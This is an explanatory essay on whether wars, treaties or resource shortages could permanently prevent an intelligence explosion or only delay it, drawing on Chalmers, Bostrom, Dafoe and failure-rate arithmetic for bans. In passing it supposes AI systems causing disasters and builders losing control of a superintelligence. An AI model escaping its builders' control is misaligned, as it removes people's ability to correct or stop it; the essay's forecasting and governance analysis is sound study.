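# Can an outside obstacle prevent an intelligence explosion permanently, or only postpone it?

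## What is the argument for an intelligence explosion, and what counts as an obstacle to it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which intelligent machines design machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines do the same, and the process soon produces superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above that of any human. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether this could happen. If it could, would an obstacle that stopped the development of artificial intelligence, such as a war, a treaty or a shortage of some vital resource, prevent an intelligence explosion or only delay it?

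The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), who imagined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

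### The argument in premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave this reasoning the form in which philosophers now usually discuss it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three grades of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

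1. Equivalence premise: there will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension premise: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification premise: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Conclusion: there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon afters", which he treats as within centuries, allowing an extra century or so. The figures are deliberately loose. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century, and the later advocates on Chalmers's list named dates between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers wanted a more cautious prediction that was still close enough to be interesting.

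Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to support the equivalence premise. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. He also argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, designers with foresight should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom object that even if evolution almost never produces intelligence, anyone who asks about it must come from a case where it did, so the human case is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) took this objection seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

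The extension premise depends on how people first make AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. Biological reproduction is not extendible, he observes, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers who have used it to build a human-level system can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

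Good's own step appears at the amplification premise, where Chalmers restates it as an induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁, call its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the line can create a successor that is at least δ more intelligent, and does so, then enough steps lead to AI++. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until the line reaches AI++. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, a line starting at human level reaches superintelligence after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the line never gets more than about 21 per cent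 above its starting point.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Every line of the argument includes the phrase "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. This definition doesn't cover everything that could prevent an explosion, so the argument doesn't amount to "this will happen unless something stops it". For example, a natural ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would rule out an explosion, but it would make the argument wrong rather than count as a defeater.

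According to Chalmers, self-amplification, correlation and manifestation together produce a singularity, his other word for an intelligence explosion. Each of these requirements can fail, and each failure is a different kind of obstacle.

Structural obstacles are failures of self-amplification. Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, humans may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish as in the halving series above. With a correlation obstacle, some capacity explodes but others don't grow with it. Programming ability might soar without any improvement in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, where the capacity exists but nobody chooses to use it or something prevents its use.

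Most of the published criticism concerns structural problems. Chalmers's main illustration of the proportionality thesis is Alan Turing, who was only modestly better at design than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Chip makers doubled the power of their hardware about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only by enormously increasing labour and capital, because research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that one component which resists improvement can slow a whole cycle of self-improvement. The overview of current objections in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control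 and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) likewise emphasizes doubtful growth assumptions, bottlenecks, limits on self-improvement, and flaws in the way people build arguments about catastrophe, and does not include wars or bans.

If Thorstad is right, no treaty is needed to prevent an intelligence explosion. Whether an outside obstacle could prevent one matters only if we assume that the capacity for an explosion exists, or will exist, and that something has to keep people or machines from using it. Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious of the three kinds.

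He divides obstacles into two kinds, based on how capacities lead to action. Someone who can do something and wants to enough will do it if circumstances are reasonably favourable. So when a capable agent doesn't act, either it isn't motivated enough or the circumstances are bad.

Situational defeaters are bad circumstances. Chalmers's examples are global war, a nanotechnology accident in which tiny self-copying machines run out of control ("gray goo"), and disasters caused by AI systems themselves. He also includes shortages of energy, money and other social resources, although he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

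Motivational defeaters include disinclination. Most people might stop wanting to create AI+ as its creation draws closer. AI+ systems might decline to create successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they see that successors would not be in their interest. Chalmers also counts active prevention by legal, financial or military means as a motivational defeater, though he finds it far from obvious that prevention could succeed indefinitely. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) shares his view of disinclination, calling it the "most (but not very) likely" defeater.

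### Where bans and shortages belong

Chalmers classes active prevention as a motivational obstacle. This makes sense if humanity is a single agent that decides not to build advanced AI, but it makes less sense for individuals. An engineer whose government has closed her laboratory still has the skill and the desire to build. By Chalmers's own test, she lacks favourable circumstances, because the closure is as external to her as a flood in the server room. Hutter avoids the problem by listing disasters, disinclination and active prevention together without grouping them further.

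From here on, a "situational" defeater means any obstacle in the builder's circumstances, including disasters, shortages and prevention by other people. A motivational defeater is not wanting to build, or wanting nobody to build. A ban can involve both, because it is a circumstance for the people it stops but depends on the motives of the people who enforce it. It can fail if people find a way around it or if the enforcers no longer want to enforce it.

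Shortages raise a different difficulty. Chalmers notes in a footnote that the line between circumstances that block a capacity and circumstances that show it never existed is blurry, and that a resource limit might fall on either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the helpful example of a trained tennis player who is miles from the nearest court, with no racquet or ball. She lacks the specific ability to serve, because she cannot do it at this moment. But she keeps the general ability, which comes from her training, and could serve as soon as someone gave her the equipment and took her to a court.

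A country that has lost its chip factories in a war but kept its engineers is in much the same position, because it can carry on once it has new factories. But if superintelligence needed more energy than any civilisation could ever collect, the obstacle would be structural. Nobody would have even the general ability, so no equipment would help. Some of Thorstad's physical constraints lie near the border between these two kinds of obstacle.

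Chalmers says the blurry line does not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for the question of permanence. A shortage is a defeater if someone could one day relieve it, but then it may end. If nobody ever could, the shortage would certainly be permanent, but it is doubtful that it prevented anything, since there was nothing people could otherwise have done.

### Soon, within centuries, or ever

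An obstacle can rule out one prediction of an intelligence explosion but not another, because the predictions cover different timescales. One is that an explosion will happen within years or a few decades. Chalmers's timetable allows centuries. A third is only that an explosion will happen eventually.

Chalmers's conclusion includes the condition "absent defeaters", so strictly speaking no war or ban could refute it. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity before any explosion. Chalmers replied, in effect, that this might or might not happen, and was content with the conditional claim. An obstacle can falsify only the bolder prediction that drops the condition.

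The prediction of an early explosion is the easiest to defeat. No ultraintelligent machine had been built by Good's date, which showed only that he was wrong about the century. The best-known recent proposals for a halt also target an early explosion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, proposes a prohibition only "until" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Those conditions might never be met, in which case the prohibition would continue indefinitely, but its text does allow for it to end.

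A timescale of centuries leaves far more room for interruptions. In reply to the objection that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon, Chalmers gave what he called seat-of-the-pants estimates: the rest of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century for whatever structure was still missing, and a third for the body and its surroundings. A schedule that long has room for a fifty-year halt but not a five-hundred-year one.

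Limiting the claim to centuries also keeps it from being trivial. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that he saw no sign these slower processes would be enough within centuries. A gain of three IQ points a decade, he noted, adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but falls well short of AI++.

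The prediction is much harder to refute without a time limit. Even five thousand years without an explosion would not refute the claim that one will happen eventually. To refute it, an obstacle has to meet what may be called the persistence requirement, which is that no actor both able and willing to complete the process ever gets a long enough opportunity to do so.

The requirement is less strict than "nobody may ever work on AI". People who don't want to build superintelligence, or can't, don't need to be stopped. A gap in the obstacle doesn't matter if it closes before anyone can finish. No single obstacle has to last forever either, since a ban might replace the effects of a war as they fade. But the requirement covers every actor, including machines, at every later date, and a single success is enough to break it. Chalmers considers the suggestion that a single AI+ system with a strong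 desire to create greater ones would make an explosion inevitable. He accepts that this may be correct if that system is the first AI+, but thinks that if it arrives later, other AI+ systems might hold it back.

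## Why would a temporary obstacle only postpone the process?

Many people who write about AI assume that a halt can only ever be a delay. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written*, an essay from a company that wants to automate the whole economy, compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the stream's way by banning some technologies and promoting others, but on this view they "only delay the inevitable". The reasoning behind such claims goes roughly like this:

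1. The obstacle leaves the capacity to build superintelligence intact, or at least recoverable.
2. Somebody still wants to build it.
3. The obstacle ends.
4. So development resumes.

The main reason to expect the capacity to survive is that technology consists largely of knowledge. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) distinguishes a tractor, which is an artefact, from the technology, the information people need to make tractors. A war can destroy every tractor in a country and still leave plenty of people who know how to build one.

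People can also rediscover lost ideas. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave an example from AI in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers worked out how to train neural networks by gradient descent (adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors) long before computation was cheap enough for the method to have much effect. Dafoe thinks that if they had missed it, somebody would probably have found it once any doctoral student could afford to experiment.

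The capacity would not survive an obstacle that killed everyone or ruined industry so thoroughly that the survivors could never rebuild it. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse of the second kind. He notes that every collapse in history was local and that other advanced societies carried on.

The usual argument about desire appeals to competition. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to a 1993 paper by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who argued that superintelligent machines would bring such advantages that people would do whatever it took to build them first. Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable*, which disputes the conclusion, describes similar reasoning inside AI companies, where people argue that if they don't build it, someone less responsible will. The premise requires only one capable group that wants the result.

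But part of this desire depends on what people expect of each other. Fisher and Severini observe that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to build it first, so some of that pressure would fade if the belief did. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) argues that the builders of a superintelligence would lose control of it and gain nothing, so rival governments share an interest in not building it. That would remove the motive only if all of them saw the danger, because a government that thought it could keep control would still have a reason to go ahead.

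If the obstacle is a disaster, an argument that it will end has to rest on how well people can repair the damage; if it is a ban, the argument has to rest on politics. People's knowledge and desire don't show that either obstacle will end. Anyone who expects a ban to last will reject the premise that it is temporary.

The argument also has a logical gap. Even if every obstacle is temporary, a new one may arise before the last one ends, so a series of them could prevent an intelligence explosion permanently.

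### Bostrom's technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture might seem to close this gap. He proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

Nick Bostrom compares technological progress to pouring sand into a large but finite box. The box stands for all the capabilities technology could provide, and the sand is research effort. Where people pour the sand determines which parts fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. People eventually get even the capabilities they neglected, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort. If this is right, a ban on AI research alone has a weakness, because work on computer chips, mathematics and the brain would keep making AI easier to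 develop.

The conjecture can't show that an obstacle will end, though, because it applies only if development efforts do not effectively cease. A few researchers might work in secret for centuries without ever having the time or equipment to make real progress, and their efforts would then have effectively ceased. Efforts to build superintelligence continue effectively only if somebody able and willing gets enough opportunity to finish, which is the persistence requirement again. Anyone who assumes that Bostrom's condition holds has therefore already assumed that no permanent obstacle exists. Bostrom points out that a person could accept the conjecture and still believe that development efforts will one day effectively cease.

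A defender could answer that the conjecture's condition concerns science as a whole. A ban on AI would leave the rest of science running, so the condition would still hold and the ban would have to fail eventually. But Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science continued. A permanent ban on AI would be an example of the second. To rule that out in advance, we would need evidence about bans, which the conjecture doesn't provide.

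The conjecture is also limited because, as Bostrom notes, obtaining a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it. Even if the conjecture has no exceptions, people could learn how to build machines that design their own successors without ever building one.

### The case against inevitability

Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong view, that AI will inevitably transform humanity, from a weak view, that it probably will. Vinge held the strong view, as does the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini place Bostrom with the weak view because he makes the outcome depend on present trends in technology continuing indefinitely and on superintelligence being feasible. He considers both conditions likely but thinks neither can be guaranteed in advance.

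Fisher and Severini argue that knowing how today's AI systems work doesn't settle which view is right, because the disagreement is largely about how history works. Their oldest example is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal production doubled. Adams later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil is more careful. He accepts that each technology levels off, but holds that a steeper successor always takes over. This is still an extrapolation, and a trend that has continued after every past interruption could end with the next one.

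In the interview, Dafoe described a similar dispute among historians and sociologists of technology. Some scholars writing between the 1960s and the 1980s treated technology as a force that followed its own logic and carried people along. A later generation, the social constructivists, looked closely at how particular inventions came about and found competing ideas, many dead ends, and no guarantee that the bicycle or the aeroplane would end up looking as it does. Dafoe noticed that scholars who study events close up tend to find human choice, while those who study long stretches of history tend to find necessity. He thinks both can be right, much as the wind causes the ripples on the sea and the Moon causes the tides.

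The postponement argument concerns long periods, so examples of short-term choice do little to weaken it. However, the long-term record is less uniform than determinists suggest. *No True Scotland* (Maas 2026) collects premodern societies that took surprising technological paths, such as Cahokia, a complex and hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. Determinists sometimes reply that such societies were not real technological civilisations. Maas answers that if we count only societies that developed certain technologies as civilisations, then the claim that all civilisations develop them is circular. The record is also biased because wooden structures don't survive as stone ones do. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning strikes burned them down completely.

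These cases show that a society can go without an important technology for a very long time, but not that the whole world can. People elsewhere were writing while Cahokia was not, and a permanent obstacle to an intelligence explosion has to work everywhere. Borretti's example of nuclear weapons has the same problem. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted them and never acquired them, which is good evidence that states can hold back, but other states had already built them. Such restraint limits how far a technology spreads, but an intelligence explosion needs to happen only once.

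Luke Drago, who founded an AI company, objects to Mechanize on different grounds. In *Technocalvinism*, he argues that people can choose which technologies to develop sooner and which later. That may well be true, but Bostrom's sandbox allows for it too, since the people pouring the sand choose which parts of the box fill first.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit accepts that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent today, but says that Mechanize ignores the possibility that this will change. A civilisation that had learned to act on shared intentions could choose its own path through the available technologies, and so could make a halt last. We can't use the history of uncoordinated societies to rule this out or to estimate how likely it is.

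### Dafoe's mechanism

Dafoe argues that military and economic competition explains why long-run trends look so regular even though individual people make the choices. No group is forced to adopt a new technology, and many may ignore it. But if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others eventually face a choice between adopting it too and losing their resources to that group. Societies often foresee this contest and adapt before it happens.

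Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered everyone who could make firearms in one place and paid them not to make any, until the country had lost the skill. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated the damage his cannons could do to the shore, and promised to return with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn all of the West's industrial techniques. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice was "time limited" because it could last only as long as Western powers chose not to force a different one. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan could hold out for so long because it was an island, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom.

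Britain is a milder case. Its small local power stations suited the country's ideas about local democracy. They lasted until the Second World War, when the extra cost became too high and Britain moved to a national grid.

The mechanism works only if separate societies compete for resources or might go to war, and if the technology gives its adopters a real advantage. It also needs time, since a society can put up with a disadvantage for generations if its neighbours are weak, distant or uninterested. Dafoe grants that the modern world fits these conditions less well than the past did, because military competition has declined a great deal and people share much more of a global culture. He thinks the pressure is still there, and notes that warnings about falling behind an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics.

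Where these conditions hold, Dafoe's account gives an independent reason to expect a deliberate halt to end, which the completion conjecture could not. However, it is only a reason to expect pressure on the halt, and how quickly the halt ends depends on who applies that pressure and how strongly. Japan's policy lasted two centuries while its rivals mostly left it alone. The analogy with AI is also imperfect, because Dafoe describes how a useful technology spreads from one society to the next. If the first society to build superintelligence lost control of it, that society would gain no advantage and nobody would copy it, but the intelligence explosion would already have happened.

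### Temporary obstacles with permanent effects

Suppose that an obstacle does end. It may still have changed something that never changes back. This could happen in at least four ways.

The obstacle might change what people want. After a disaster caused by AI, the survivors might lose all interest in building more of it and raise their children to feel the same. To prevent an intelligence explosion permanently, this lack of interest would have to persist among people with no memory of the disaster and extend to people who grew up elsewhere. It would also have to have fewer exceptions over time. If Bostrom is right that general progress makes neglected technologies easy, a project that once took a nation's resources may later take only a small group's, and it is much harder to ensure that no small group dissents than that no nation does.

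The obstacle, or the attempt it interrupted, might also use up something a second attempt would need, such as easily mined coal. If a war threw humanity back to farming, much of the coal nearest the surface would already be gone. Whether this would stop the survivors depends on what made the industrial revolution possible, and historians disagree about that. Maas lists cheap coal as one explanation among several. Others emphasise a large population, basic manufacturing techniques such as cast iron, the printing press, or a "culture of improvement". If coal was decisive, there might never be a second industrial revolution, or computer chips. Survivors with a library could be better placed than eighteenth-century inventors were if printing or culture mattered more. This problem would arise only after a very deep collapse, because a treaty or a temporary shortage of chips would leave industry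 intact.

A temporary obstacle can also change who holds power, a possibility Bostrom considers in a shorter version of his essay. In the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped its growth, others kept developing until they were strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. This is Dafoe's mechanism, and it needs an outside competitor. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level, such as a world government. A singleton would have no outside competitor, and new surveillance and law enforcement technologies might also protect it from revolt. A ten-year war could therefore have a permanent effect if it left behind a singleton that endured and never stopped opposing superintelligence.

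Finally, a temporary obstacle can give people time to set up another one. An invented example shows how a chain of obstacles could succeed and how it could fail.

Suppose a war wrecks the world's chip factories, and engineers need thirty years to restore them. In year 25 the major powers sign a treaty against building superintelligence. The treaty collapses in year 75, and the powers don't agree on a new one until year 81. Suppose also that a determined group's breakout time, the time it would need to build superintelligence once free to work, is ten years. The group has had only the six years between the treaties, so the obstacles have together kept it from building superintelligence, although none of them lasted longer than fifty years.

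Now suppose the new treaty collapses in year 130 and its replacement comes into force in year 135. The five-year gap is again shorter than the breakout time, but the group already did six years of work in the earlier gap. If it kept its results, it needs only four more years and finishes in year 134. Keeping each gap shorter than the breakout time is therefore not enough, because progress adds up across gaps unless someone finds and destroys the results in between.

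A single gap between obstacles can let the process finish if it lasts long enough. If the powers had taken twelve years to agree on their second treaty, the group would have finished before the treaty came into force, and no later treaty could have undone the result. A gap can also open when one obstacle immediately follows another but covers fewer parties. The war stopped everyone who needed new chips, but the treaty binds only the states that signed it, so a state that didn't sign is free to resume as soon as the factories reopen.

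An endless chain of temporary obstacles is still possible. But new obstacles won't keep arising by chance at the right moments, so people would have to keep choosing to add them.

### What a delay of centuries would refute

Someone might reply that a long enough delay is effectively the same as prevention. For example, if a succession of wars and treaties delayed superintelligence for 600 years, the delay would outlast even Chalmers's timetable.

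The reply is correct, but the undated prediction would still stand. Borretti suggests a useful term for keeping such claims apart, "n-inevitable", which means inevitable within n years. A 600-year halt would show that superintelligence had not been 500-inevitable, but not whether it had been 5,000-inevitable. Borretti wants to stop people arguing that because superintelligence will come some day, we may as well build it now. It would be equally mistaken to conclude from a delay of centuries that it will never come.

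Bostrom similarly asks people who doubt that technology will ever transform human nature whether they doubt that it is feasible or only that it will happen soon. He also asks whether they would still doubt it if the period were two hundred years, or ten thousand.

The undated claim has its own weakness, because humanity may not last ten thousand years. The philosopher John Leslie, whom Bostrom cites, put the chance that humanity will fail to survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, partly on the basis of a controversial statistical argument. If Leslie's figure were right, a five-century halt would have about a 30 per cent chance of outlasting humanity. If it did, a temporary obstacle would have prevented an intelligence explosion permanently. The claim that such an obstacle only postpones the explosion therefore assumes that it will end while people are still alive to build the machines.

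## How long, and across how many actors, would an obstacle have to hold?

Leslie's 30 per cent is a guess about how long humanity will last. To compare that with how long an obstacle would last, we also need the obstacle's failure rate, which is the chance per year that it gives way, given that it has held so far. Nobody has measured this rate for a ban on superintelligence, because the world has never had such a ban, so the rates in the examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

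Suppose the obstacle's failure rate, h, stays at 1 per cent a year. The obstacle then has a 99 per cent chance of lasting one year and a 99 per cent of 99 per cent chance, or about 98 per cent, of lasting two. For small rates, the chance of lasting T years is very close to exp(−hT), which is e (about 2.718) to the power −hT. The product hT is the accumulated risk. Over a century it reaches 1, and the chance of lasting is exp(−1), or about 37 per cent. Over a millennium it reaches 10, and the chance falls to about 0.005 per cent, or one in 22,000.

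If an obstacle has a constant 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years, and if it is still in place after 500 years, it has an even chance of lasting another 69. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a halt that would last as long as people needed it, "be that years, decades, or centuries". To have an even chance of lasting three centuries, an obstacle would need a failure rate of about 0.23 per cent a year. For a billion years, roughly how long the Earth may stay habitable, the rate would have to be about 7 in 10 billion a year. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the yearly chance that an extinction-level asteroid hits the Earth at about one in 100 million, which is about fourteen times as high.

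Even an obstacle that good would eventually fail if its failure rate h is constant and above zero. As the time T increases, hT grows without limit and the chance that the obstacle lasts approaches zero.

### Does any yearly risk make failure certain?

This suggests a quick argument against permanent prevention: every obstacle has some chance of failing each year, so every obstacle fails in the end.

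People have argued in the same way about nuclear war for decades. Hellman's Cold War chapter *Nuclear War* compares deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone playing with a 600-chambered revolver can expect to live a hundred times longer than someone playing with a six-chambered one, but will still die if the game never stops. Hellman counts every small war, false alarm and drunken officer as another pull of the trigger, and concludes that nuclear war is virtually inevitable over a century. The physicist David Gross still uses a constant rate. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' press release *Renewed Warning* (2026), he puts the risk of nuclear war at around 2 per cent a year, twice as high as at the end of the twentieth century. That rate gives an even chance of war within about 34 years, which is the "half-life" of civilisation in the release's headline.

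Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) calculated in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that if people cut the yearly risk of war by the same proportion every year, the chance that war ever happens stays below 1. For example, a risk that starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth each year adds up to about an 18 per cent chance of war over all future time. But if the cuts themselves shrink, so that the first is 5 per cent and each later one is only nine-tenths as large as the one before, the risk never drops below about 0.6 per cent a year, and war is again certain in the long run.

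In general, whether an obstacle can last for ever depends on the sum of its failure rates over all future years. If the sum is infinite, the obstacle is certain to fail. If the sum is a finite number H, the chance that the obstacle never fails is exp(−H), which is above zero. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, applies the same rule to anything that might last for ever, from a computer file to a civilisation. He converts the sum into "years at risk", the number of years at the initial rate that would carry the same total risk as the whole infinite future. For example, if an obstacle's failure rate starts at 2 per cent a year and shrinks by a factor of e every 50 years, its entire future carries the same risk as 50 years at a constant 2 per cent. The sum is therefore 1, and the obstacle has a 37 per cent chance of never failing, even though it could fail in any year.

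The quick argument is therefore circular. Some risk of failure every year makes eventual failure certain only if the risk stays above a fixed level or falls too slowly, and someone who believes in permanent prevention would deny that it does either.

Hellman accepts that nuclear risk has varied enormously. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10 per cent of all the risk in the 66 years he considers. But nobody knows when the next such month will come, so he uses a constant average rate, which he estimates at about 1 per cent a year, give or take a factor of three. At that rate, a child born today is more likely than not to experience a nuclear war.

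An average failure rate is reasonable for a forecast of one lifetime, but not for a claim about all future time. At a constant annual failure rate of 1 per cent, an obstacle has a 52 per cent chance of lasting 66 years and no chance of lasting for ever. If the rate starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, those chances are 59 per cent and 24 per cent. Observing 66 years without a failure would therefore hardly help anyone tell which pattern the obstacle follows. Similarly, the lifetimes of past treaties and states may suggest a starting rate, but no record is long enough to establish what happens to the rate in the long run.

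In an exchange that Susan D'Agostino introduced for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Hellman and the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf disagreed about whether nuclear risk requires a quantitative analysis. Hellman argues that such an analysis can settle a practical dispute. The former US defence secretary James Schlesinger expected his country to rely on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", and a failure rate anywhere near 1 per cent makes that look reckless. But for permanent prevention, the exact rate matters less than whether it falls over time. Any obstacle with a constant failure rate will eventually fail, although one with a rate of 0.3 per cent will probably last much longer than one with a rate of 3 per cent.

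Permanent prevention would still be hard. In the example with a 37 per cent chance of never failing, the yearly risk has to drop below one in a million within 500 years and to about 4 in 100 billion within a thousand. The risk from every separate cause of failure has to shrink in this way, because if even one stays constant, the yearly risks add up to infinity. Hellman makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. He thinks halving the arsenals would not change the eventual result, and that people would have to deal with each of the small risks and the "mentality of war" behind them.

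### Does a long record help?

One reason to expect the failure rate to fall is that old institutions often seem sturdier than new ones. Similarly, a book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that appeared three years ago. In *The Lindy Effect*, Toby Ord (2023) shows that this tendency, known as the Lindy effect, can arise even if nothing becomes sturdier with age.

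Suppose an obstacle has a constant but unknown failure rate, which we think is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 per cent a year. Obstacles with high rates tend to fail early, so our estimate of the rate falls with each year that this one survives, and eventually comes close to 1/t, where t is the obstacle's age in years. When new, the obstacle has a 10 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 1 per cent chance of lasting a millennium. If we knew that the rate was 5 per cent, the middle of the range, its chance of lasting a century would be only 0.7 per cent. Ord stresses that our estimate changes because we learn more about the obstacle, which remains as fragile as it always was.

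An obstacle whose failure rate falls as 1/t, where t is its age, is still certain to fail eventually. If the rate is k/t for some positive constant k, the chance that an obstacle of age t₀ survives to age t is (t₀/t)^k. When k is 1, that chance halves every time the obstacle's age doubles, so it approaches zero. A smaller k only slows the decline. The table compares three obstacles that each start with a failure rate of 2 per cent a year.

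| How the failure rate changes | Chance of lasting 100 more years | Chance of lasting 1,000 more years | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 14% | 2 in a billion | 0 |
| Falls as 1/t, starting when the obstacle is 50 years old | 33% | 5% | 0 |
| Shrinks by a factor of e every 50 years | 42% | 37% | 37% |

Over a century the two falling rates give fairly similar results. They differ greatly over longer periods, which is why a good record over a few generations is weak evidence that an obstacle will hold permanently.

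The Lindy effect also has limits. Ord notes that it fades if we are sure the failure rate is above some minimum, however small, because we then can't conclude from long survival that the rate is close to zero. It disappears if the rate grows exponentially, as human death rates do in later life. This might be true of a ban if technical progress made it steadily easier to evade. Ord also warns against relying on the effect far beyond the range of the evidence, since something missing from the model might cut short the longest lifetimes.

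Gott's rule is a well-known version of the same idea. The astrophysicist Richard Gott treats the moment we observe something as a random point in its lifetime, which gives it an even chance of lasting at least as long again. In 1969 he used this method to predict that the Berlin Wall would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that forecasters should take into account the time scales that most things have of their own. A new play, for example, has to survive its first reviews and then the departure of its star. For a ban on AI, the equivalents might be changes of government, dates when members can withdraw, and the retirement of everyone who remembers why their country joined.

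A long record could still support permanence if we thought the failure rate might be exactly zero. Someone who gives a 5 per cent probability to an obstacle being unable to fail must give at least a 5 per cent probability to its lasting for ever, and should raise that figure with each year it survives. The chance of permanence also rises with survival if the failure rate falls fast enough for its sum over all future years to be finite. The obstacle that starts with a 37 per cent chance of never failing has a 69 per cent chance if it survives its first 50 years, and 87 per cent if it survives a hundred. But we would need a reason to believe that the rate is zero or falls that fast, and the obstacle's age alone can't provide one.

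### If humanity ends first

To prevent an intelligence explosion permanently, an obstacle only has to outlast humanity. Let h be the yearly chance that the obstacle fails, and m the yearly chance of human extinction from causes other than an intelligence explosion. If h and m are constant and the two events are independent, the chance that extinction comes first is m/(h + m). With h at 1 per cent and m at 0.1 per cent, that is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

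Leslie's estimate of a 30 per cent chance over five centuries is about 0.07 per cent a year, which would reduce the 9 per cent to just under 7. To have an even chance of outlasting humanity, an obstacle would need a failure rate no higher than humanity's own. That is much easier to meet than 7 in 10 billion, but only on the assumption that humanity is fragile. If asteroids were the only threat and Hellman's figure were right, an obstacle with a 1 per cent failure rate would have about one chance in a million of outlasting us.

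The formula is less reliable if the two events have a common cause. A world war, for instance, could both end a ban and make human extinction more likely. The extinction rate might also fall, for example if people settled other planets. A ban would then have to last longer and cover more territory.

### More actors, more chances to fail

So far h has described the obstacle as a whole. But the obstacle must keep holding against every actor able and willing to build superintelligence, so h depends on how many there are. Scher and colleagues want their proposed halt enforced globally because one builder anywhere would put everyone in danger.

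Suppose there are 50 such actors, whether governments, companies or smaller groups, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of breaking out. The chance that all of them stay within the ban for a year is 0.999 to the power of 50, or 95.1 per cent, so the chance that at least one breaks out is 4.9 per cent. The cumulative chance of a breakout passes 50 per cent within 14 years. With only one actor, that would take nearly 700 years.

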